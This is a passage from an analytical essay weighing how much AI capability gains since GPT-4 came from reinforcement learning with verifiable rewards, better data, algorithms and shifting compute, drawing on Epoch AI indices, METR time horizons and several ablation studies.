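Training can also look more effective than it was if the starting score understates what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed claims about RLVR, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could greatly raise Qwen's initial score.

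Chance also affects scores on small benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that changing only the random seed can move a model's score by several percentage points. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, two runs will differ by more than ten points over a third of the time. Averaging many runs reduces this noise, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics.

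The same caution applies to the evidence against RLVR. In the Tsinghua comparison, the base model solved 23 AIME problems, which included all 19 that the RLVR-trained model solved. A gap of four problems could easily be chance, since four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. The overall pattern is more convincing because it recurs across many tests, and ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains are very unlikely to be luck.

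### Small models and theorem provers

Nearly all these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the runs were short. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, or about 460,000 rollouts, compared with more than five million for R1-Zero. In a later NeurIPS talk, they extended the finding to Magistral Medium, a mid-2025 model they called near-frontier, but they described the experiment as preliminary.

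AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open. They can't have copied those proofs from their training text, because nobody had written them. This doesn't prove that RLVR supplied the ability, because newer base models, tools and far more test-time compute may also have contributed. Outsiders can't run the base models thousands of times to see whether they could find the proofs without RLVR.

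Still, the proofs make the supposed ceiling look less important. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense a base model could already have written any proof. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which is too rarely for anyone to obtain the proof in practice, even though the model is capable of every step. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the proof more than a third of the time.

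In their talk, Yue and colleagues suggested that RLVR might overcome its current limits with more varied tasks, better exploration, feedback before the final answer, and tools. They also supported training on problems at the edge of a model's ability, citing a controlled study of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The largest labs already train on long tasks with tools, so results from small models that answer mathematics problems in a single turn may underestimate what current training can teach.

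## How much of the progress since GPT-4 came from these methods?

Benchmarks usually give a model one attempt at each question, so a method that only makes a model more reliable still raises its score. RLVR could therefore account for much of the measured progress even if it taught models nothing new. Training the same leading model with and without each method would measure that method's contribution directly, but labs rarely publish such comparisons. Most estimates are inferred from scores, release dates and guesses about training compute.

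### Reading a gain off the compute curve

Epoch AI made the most direct attempt in August 2025, when it estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models, measured against extra pretraining. The method has five steps:

1. Take a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and collect each model's training compute and its score on one benchmark.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, that predicts the score from the compute.
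3. Pair a reasoning model with the model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
4. Find where the reasoning model's score falls on the curve, and read off the compute at that point.
5. Divide that figure by the compute used to train the non-reasoning model.

OpenAI would have needed roughly nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match o1's score on the science test GPQA Diamond without reasoning training. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

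The result depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Suppose a non-reasoning model scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 76%. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to about 3.2, which adds 1.15 to their natural logarithm. If ten times more compute normally adds 1.2, the gain is 10^(1.15/1.2), or about 9. If it normally adds 0.8, the gain is about 28. Epoch AI had few models to fit its curves to, so it couldn't estimate the steepness precisely.

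It repeated the calculation on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, using several versions of o1 and o3, and again found gains of around ten. For Anthropic's models, it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The resulting estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

The Claude comparison also shows roughly how much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer thinking, because users can turn Claude 3.7's extended thinking on or off. The two contributed about equally, which means roughly threefold each because compute-equivalent gains multiply. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so the share credited to training includes some benefit from longer answers. Extended thinking increased output by another 10 to 20 times.

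Epoch AI calls several features of its method "quite suspicious". The total gain depends on how long the model reasons. Benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, and some of the pairings are guesses. For example, o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If the newer models on the curve had better algorithms as well as more compute, the curve also overstates the effect of compute, and the estimate for reasoning is too low.

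Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with the final R1 may understate what reasoning training added. DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of that training.

Reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, but gained more than five percentage points on most of the others. They showed little benefit on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, in which models guess where a photo was taken, though several beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers. Most benchmarks have clear right answers, so the share of everyday work that gains nothing from reasoning is probably larger than a tenth.

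### How big is a tenfold gain?

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey, which predates reasoning models, covered five kinds of post-training technique: tool use, prompting, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. On the benchmarks where they helped, most improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. Setting one up always took less than 10% of the pretraining compute, and often less than 0.1%. Most didn't increase the compute needed to run the model, though a few increased it as much as a hundredfold.

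These gains can't be multiplied together, because many apply to different tasks and some overlap. For example, choosing the best of several answers uses extra computation to catch mistakes, as longer reasoning often does. Epoch AI thinks the gain from reasoning is similar in size to many of the earlier ones but applies to a wider range of tasks.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year. It uses models released between 2023 and 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to measure the yearly fall.

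The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the lowest was based on only two models, released five weeks apart. Overall, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

A commenter objected that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had caused the high figure because they took so much compute to train. When Scher left both out, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter dropped that explanation. The commenter still thought the estimates were too high, because developers are more likely to have trained newer models towards the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the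 compute from training to use. But both agreed that the older estimate of threefold a year was too low.

Scher's estimate measures catch-up, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier because once one company has built a capable model, others can train smaller models on its outputs. The estimate also combines the effects of pretraining, data, distillation and every kind of post-training, so it gives no separate figure for RLVR.

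Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed Scher's estimate and several others in February 2026. None fully captured post-training, because companies publish too little about how much compute they spend on it. The only estimate for post-training alone was threefold a year, from an Anthropic safety policy that includes no reasoning for it. Ho's tentative guess for all software progress was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

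If Ho's guess is right, reasoning models contributed about as much as one year of software progress. About 2.4 years passed between GPT-4's release and Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning. If software improved tenfold a year, it would have improved 250-fold in that time, and a tenfold gain from reasoning would be about two-fifths of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 50-fold a year, reasoning's share would be a quarter. At twofold a year, the total improvement would be only about fivefold, less than the supposed gain from reasoning alone. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether reasoning produced most of the software progress, and this calculation leaves out the growth in training compute.

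### Counting points on a broader scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the need to know how much compute each model used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. A computer then finds the values that bring

σ( α × (*C* − *D*) )

as close as possible to the models' actual scores, where σ is the same function that reward models use. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

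These are some of the scores in the September 2026 data from Epoch AI:

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | No | 127.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | No | 135.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

In December 2024, o1 was 16.5 points ahead of GPT-4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model, was 9 points ahead. By that comparison, reasoning accounted for about 7.5 points, or a little under half of the progress since GPT-4.

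The same comparison is harder for later models, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. It finds that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year up to GPT-4.5, while the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year. If the slower trend had continued, non-reasoning models would have reached about 144 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 18 or 19 points higher, and that gap is about half of the 36 points gained since GPT-4.

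But the non-reasoning models didn't improve steadily. Their best score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. If that later pace had continued, non-reasoning models would have reached about 152 by June 2026. Reasoning would then account for about 10 of the 36 points, or less than a third.

Either way, the difference can't all be due to RLVR. Later reasoning models also had better data and more compute, both in training and for each answer. But developers may have used some RLVR on models that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning, which would make RLVR's share look too small. A point on the index also may not always represent the same amount of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

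### Did progress speed up too early?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in Epoch's capabilities index rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year around 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which is before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. If RLVR had caused the acceleration, the change should have come around then.

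Epoch AI's fitting method explains at least part of this. It used two straight lines that had to meet, so the trend could not jump. If reasoning models started well ahead of other models and then improved faster, the steeper line has to begin before they existed in order to reach their scores. Epoch AI's separate trends for the two kinds of model show how large this effect can be. In September 2024, the reasoning trend was 4.7 points above the other one and rising 7.8 points a year faster, so the two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards. An early bend is therefore to be expected even if reasoning models caused all of the acceleration.

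Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and compared how well each predicted the next six months. It used four measures: the index, a mathematics index, a programming test called WeirdML, and the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On every measure except WeirdML, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were among the best fits. In these fits, reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, though several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well.

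WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on. But the data included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed with a given probability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

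Researchers disagree about when this trend changed. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, just after o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong forum post, puts the change in February or March 2024. In thousands of repeat fits, each leaving out a random fifth of the models, 95% of the dates fell before mid-May. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* finds a change in March for the 50% horizon and April for the 80% horizon. Korenblit also places it in early 2024, but found that a straight line fitted almost as well. Fits that force two lines to meet would also put the change too early here.

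That doesn't explain everything, because several models without long reasoning were already on the faster METR trend. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that Anthropic had used an early form of RLVR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering when it came out in June 2024. If so, RLVR caused some of the progress before o1, but this is only a guess. The post rules out RLHF as the cause because OpenAI had used it on InstructGPT two years earlier.

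The author later drew separate lines for models with and without long reasoning, and concluded that reasoning was probably responsible. But labs may have started spending much more on RLVR at the same time, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer answers.

The index and METR's measure also aren't entirely independent evidence. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, so a shared flaw in measurement could make both trends appear to speed up together.

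The dates don't rule out RLVR as the main cause of the faster trend. Progress in non-reasoning models is a stronger reason to doubt that it was the only cause. These models gained ten points on Epoch AI's index between April 2024 and February 2025, so something else must have been improving them unless their developers were already using a lot of RLVR.

### The trend in late 2026

METR's original data showed the 50% time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growing a little over threefold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR evaluations of public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue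 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The exact rate depends on which tasks METR includes. In the January version, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate of its time horizon.

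The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI models, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. If RLVR is driving much of the progress, models should improve most where a program can check their answers. The weaker results on judgement tasks fit this pattern and support attributing a large share of the progress to RLVR, although developers have also put a lot of other work into mathematics and programming.

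The latest gains are even harder to attribute because AI has contributed to the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and that it attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the work. If that share applies on a logarithmic scale, AI assistance made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and everything else contributed a factor of only 1.15. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

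Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, credits part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, which produced more progress for the same research effort. Reinforcement learning may also have contributed indirectly by helping to train the models that now do some of the research.

### The three methods compared

The table lists the measurements for each method. RLVR has the largest gains on tests of ability, but the estimates that cover many benchmarks also include the effect of longer answers.

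| Method | What researchers measured | Size of the gain | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People's choices between InstructGPT and GPT-3 | People chose InstructGPT 85% of the time | Strong for preference, but it predates GPT-4 |
| RLHF | GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams, before and after | 0.3 points | Good for this kind of test, but only one model |
| Preference training with DPO | Tülu 3's average on 12 tests, before and after | About 4 points, roughly half from a preference test | Good for open models, but some of the gain may be distillation |
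| Character training | Average of five tests on three small models, each with two personas | About 0.2 points | Fair for small models, with no public comparison for leading ones |
| RLVR | R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, before and after | From 15.6% to 77.9% | Strong for contest mathematics, though some of the gain may come from learning the prompt format |
| RLVR with longer answers | Epoch AI's comparison of early reasoning models with their likely predecessors | Equivalent to about 10 times the pretraining compute on mathematics and science tests | Good evidence of a large gain, weak on its exact size |
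| RLVR and everything that changed with it | Epoch AI's index, compared with two projections for non-reasoning models | Between about 30% and 50% of the points gained from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | Weak, because it depends on how non-reasoning models would have improved |

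## Were the gains due to algorithms, or to data and compute?

Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any progress that growth in compute can't explain, which includes gains from better training data. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, writes that most software progress might come from data quality, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. If so, people may be crediting training methods with gains that came from collecting, filtering and writing better training data.

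### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, divides progress into compute, algorithms and data, and argues that data has contributed far more than algorithms in recent years.

The main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. According to Millidge, the two have nearly identical architectures and training setups, yet Qwen3 is far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, some of which contained mathematics or code. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to resemble the tasks people test models on. Nobody measures recall of obscure forum posts from 2008, at which Llama 2 is probably better.

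The comparison is imperfect because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training on more text takes more compute. Alibaba used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 too, so the effect of the data has to be judged from the base models. Millidge acknowledges that the argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

Labs behave as if data matters. Millidge puts the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from big AI labs. The money pays for doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning, as well as for working copies of websites such as Airbnb and recordings of people using them. Byrnes thinks companies wouldn't spend billions a year on expert data if it didn't improve their best models. That is a fair inference, but we can't infer the size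 of the improvement from the spending.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also belongs under data. Byrnes suggests it is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year, since small models improve whenever the large models they learn from do. But distillation only passes on abilities that another model already has. It also isn't essential, since Microsoft AI chose not to use any text generated by language models when pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove such text from its data.

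Millidge makes one large exception, counting the switch to RLVR and the discovery of how to do mid-training as truly algorithmic improvements, though both depend heavily on their datasets. Millidge adds that RLVR became possible partly because better data had produced base models that succeeded often enough to earn some reward.

### Swapping the data and the recipe

Millidge suggested testing this by holding compute fixed, training old and new model designs on old and new data, and seeing which change helps more. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran much of that experiment in September 2026 for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages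 that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from a much larger scrape of the web.

They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the newest data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newest recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

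The gains from newer data and newer recipes overlapped. Using the newest of both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the separate gains had multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold.

The result also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and learning from patents or code does little to improve scores on those. The collections might have ranked differently on programming tests.

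Model size also matters. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large one can learn from almost anything and may run short of text if its developers filter too strictly. Many changes to model design exist to stop big training runs from failing or running out of memory, so an experiment with small models shows little of their benefit. The experiment also covers only pretraining, which Patel and Han say is not the most important part of recent progress, because so many of the last two years' gains came from reinforcement learning.

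### Why an old algorithm can keep improving

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the algorithms behind the gains. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If many separate inventions produced that gain, removing them one by one should reveal their contributions.

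Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they increased it by less than a factor of 10. With published estimates for the innovations the researchers didn't test, the total was less than a factor of 100.

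Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that become more valuable as models grow. The biggest was replacing LSTMs, the standard language networks before 2017, with Transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can access any earlier token directly.

The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. They measured how far each model's loss, which falls as prediction improves, was above an assumed minimum of 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to come within 3.4 of that minimum, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. If the trend continues for larger models, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much compute at 2017 levels and 352 times as much at 2023 levels.

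A small example shows why the gap widens. Suppose a new network's loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.10) and an old network's in proportion to C^(−0.08), where C is compute in units that make the two equal at C = 1. To match the new network at compute C, the old one needs C^1.25, so the advantage is

C^1.25 / C = C^0.25.

That is tenfold at C = 10,000 and a hundredfold at C = 100,000,000. Nobody has to invent anything in between.

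The other scale-dependent change was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Developers following the earlier rule made their models too large and trained them on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times more compute-efficient at 2023 levels of compute. It is hard to say whether this was an improvement in algorithms or in data, since the algorithmic change was to use more data.

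With smaller changes included, the total comes to 3,360 times, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger. The extrapolation is also long, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to how steeply LSTMs improve.

The measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. Compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. A series of growing Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network, improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same series shows no yearly improvement relative to ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

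The study stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, so it can't show how much RLHF or RLVR contributed. It is also weak evidence against Millidge, because it included no experiments on datasets and measured models by how well they predicted text. Better data might greatly improve a model's answers to mathematics problems with little change in how well it predicts ordinary web pages.

This weakens the view that progress comes from a steady supply of new techniques. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the effects of reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. That would fit its history, since the policy gradient was more than thirty years old by the time base models were good enough for it to produce o1.

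### Progress with the data held fixed

Gundlach later studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that rules out better data as a cause of faster training. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. They all use the same dataset and the same eight GPUs, and they document every change behind a new record.

Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this size improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. Better data and better use of it would add perhaps another factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for about 60% of the gain, which is the reverse of Patel and Han's result.

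The factor of ten probably overstates the value of better text. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times, whereas people who reproduce it today usually train on each page only once. OpenAI could have gotten much of the gain by collecting more pages of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that quality alone accounts for a factor of two to four, and concludes that how developers used their data mattered more than the data itself.

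This counts against the strongest form of the data argument, that algorithms hardly mattered. But contestants can win with tricks that work only on one small model, so some of the 30-fold gain might disappear at a larger size. Gundlach is also more sympathetic to the data argument for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Models have improved most on those tests since GPT-4, and a contest about predicting web text provides little evidence about them.

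Byrnes offers a third breakdown, using nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the factors below, and the shares are calculated from their logarithms.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
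| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software optimised for the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Byrnes didn't measure these numbers separately, but chose them to see whether plausible values could account for the total of 600. Still, all three estimates put the gain from data at around ten (12 for Patel and Han, 10 for Gundlach and 8 for Byrnes), while they disagree much more about algorithms. The agreement on data is weaker than it looks because all three start from GPT-2 or its training data, and none tests a large model.

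The line between algorithms and compute is just as vague. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, but after it buys more chips, it uses only 40% of the larger cluster's. Its engineers then get that back to 60%. They have made training 1.5 times more efficient, but an outsider would see a company with more chips using them as well as before. Counting both the new chips and the 1.5-fold improvement counts part of the progress twice.

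### How far mid-training goes

Since GPT-4, much of the best data has gone into mid-training, the stage just before reinforcement learning. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese account, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Millidge said people had badly underestimated mid-training, in a September 2026 discussion on Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Millidge estimated that large amounts of synthetic reasoning data already bring a model 80% of the way to the final reinforcement learning checkpoint.

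Other research supports this. *PRISM*, a 2026 study of several models, found that mid-training on a balanced mixture of mathematics, code and science raised mathematics scores by up to 30 points and programming scores by up to 10. This mid-training also made later reinforcement learning more effective and more stable. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports that mid-training changes more than 90% of a model's weights, while reinforcement learning changes about 5%, mostly in the first 200 to 400 steps. The model's internal representations after reinforcement learning closely resemble those before it.

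However, the number of weights that change is a poor guide to how much a model gains. O'Neill said that during reinforcement learning a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%. A small adjustment can therefore make a nearly useless model reliable at a task. Millidge's 80% is also hard to interpret without knowing the test. If mid-training takes a model from 10% to 74% and reinforcement learning takes it to 90%, mid-training has supplied 80% of the gain, but reinforcement learning has removed more than half of the remaining errors.

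A larger problem with reading the remark as 80% data and 20% reinforcement learning is that some of the synthetic reasoning comes from models that have already been through reinforcement learning. Much of R1's fine-tuning data came from such models.

R1 learned from solutions that an earlier round of reinforcement learning had discovered, so looking only at its last round would make the method seem hardly to matter. The same is true of models trained on a competitor's outputs. Schulman said in the conversation that so many open models had distilled Claude that they all write like it. Whatever Claude gained from Anthropic's training methods has presumably spread along with the style.

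The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the training that came before it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* tested this with synthetic reasoning problems, which let the researchers control what a model had seen at each stage. Reinforcement learning increased the share of problems a model could solve in 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the reinforcement learning problems were difficult but within the model's reach. Good mid-training could therefore increase or reduce the later gains from reinforcement learning, depending on which problems it leaves difficult but within reach.

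### When compute moves to another stage

A single figure for training compute can be misleading. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores more than 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A fall in total compute can hide a rise in the compute used for reinforcement learning. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a large model and 2 for reinforcement learning. It then uses 10 to pretrain a smaller model and 20 for reinforcement learning, and the smaller model scores higher. Total compute has fallen from 102 to 30, so better algorithms may seem to explain the gain. But compute for reinforcement learning has risen tenfold, and the lab might have got a poor result without that increase.

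Smaller models also generate more reinforcement learning data for the same compute. A model a tenth of the size can write roughly ten times as many tokens. A lab that has just found a productive use for rollouts may therefore get better results by training a modest base model on many rollouts than by training a huge one on very few.

The algorithm made this trade worthwhile, and compute then produced much of the gain. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that more reinforcement learning compute was producing major improvements, and that labs were focused on scaling it further. Epoch AI expected the fall in total compute to be temporary, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-5.

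### Is a reinforcement learning environment data or an algorithm?

Millidge counts environments as data. That seems right for the tasks, which people have to collect or write, and which teach some skills and not others. The grader is less like ordinary data, because it gives the model no example to copy, and the model can make thousands of different attempts at one task. One could also argue that synthetic text of any kind is an algorithmic achievement, because producing it takes better algorithms.

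In pretraining, it makes some sense to ask how much each part contributed. Patel and Han found that adding up the separate effects of the data and the recipe explained 88% of the variation in their models' scores. The question makes less sense in reinforcement learning, because the environments and the learning method depend on each other. Suppose a model scores 40% on a programming test. Adding a thousand environments without a method for learning from rewards leaves the score at 40%, because the environments contain no answers to imitate. Adding the method without environments also leaves it at 40%, because the model has nothing to practise on. Adding both raises it to 70%, so whichever is added second appears to have produced all 30 points.

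For most purposes, it is more useful to count the environments as data and the rule for learning from rewards as the algorithm, because a lab can use the same rule for mathematics, programming and web research, while each new kind of work usually needs its own tasks and graders. Competitors can also copy the rule from a paper, but a lab can keep its tasks and graders to itself. By this accounting, RLVR was a real algorithmic advance, but data and compute have probably produced much of what labs have gained from it since.

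The distinction matters for forecasts because if progress depends on experts building environments for every skill, it can go only as fast as they work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that such limits would slow an acceleration driven by AI research but wouldn't stop it. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks environments improved over the past two years mostly because labs learned what to build. Greenblatt also pointed out to Patel and Han that much past work on pretraining data consisted of trying a change and measuring the result, which AI researchers could do themselves.

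It also matters how far training in one environment improves a model's work elsewhere. In 2025, Millidge saw the labs' need for so many expert examples and environments as a reason to expect slower progress, because it suggested that models still lacked a general ability to learn. In the September 2026 conversation, Millidge said that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice and that models were unlikely to excel only at what people had put into an environment.

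## What happens to the returns as reinforcement learning gets more compute?

In early 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI used 67% of their combined compute for pretraining and 5% for post-training and reinforcement learning. By the end of 2026, according to the SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert reproduces, they use 7% for pretraining and 55% for post-training.

Pretraining compute could have grown even as its share fell. If the companies' total compute grew tenfold over the period, 7% of the new total would be slightly more than 67% of the old one. The 55% also probably includes much more than the final training runs of finished models, since Epoch AI finds that such runs use only a small fraction of research and development compute.

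The shift multiplied reinforcement learning's compute by up to eleven, on top of any growth in the total. Labs can't do this again, because giving post-training the other 45% of the budget would less than double its compute. From here, reinforcement learning's compute can grow only about as fast as the total, so it matters a great deal how much each further increase improves the models.

### How much a model learns from one attempt

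In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token out of GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token. A model that already predicts text well learns less, about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining by Ord's estimate.

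In reinforcement learning, a rollout of 10,000 tokens may end in a single pass or fail, which provides at most one bit of information. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a rollout of a million tokens, it is three million times less.

A pass or fail is worth a full bit only if the two are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result is worth

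−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. This comes to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because a failure that everyone expected reveals little.

R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Training on this small amount of feedback still raised the model's AIME accuracy about fivefold.

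Ord accepts that the method may still work, because the bit count is only an upper limit on learning, graders can sometimes give partial credit, and much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord's best guess is that the lack of information makes models' abilities narrower. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expects fewer unplanned abilities like those people discovered in GPT-3 and GPT-4 after their release.

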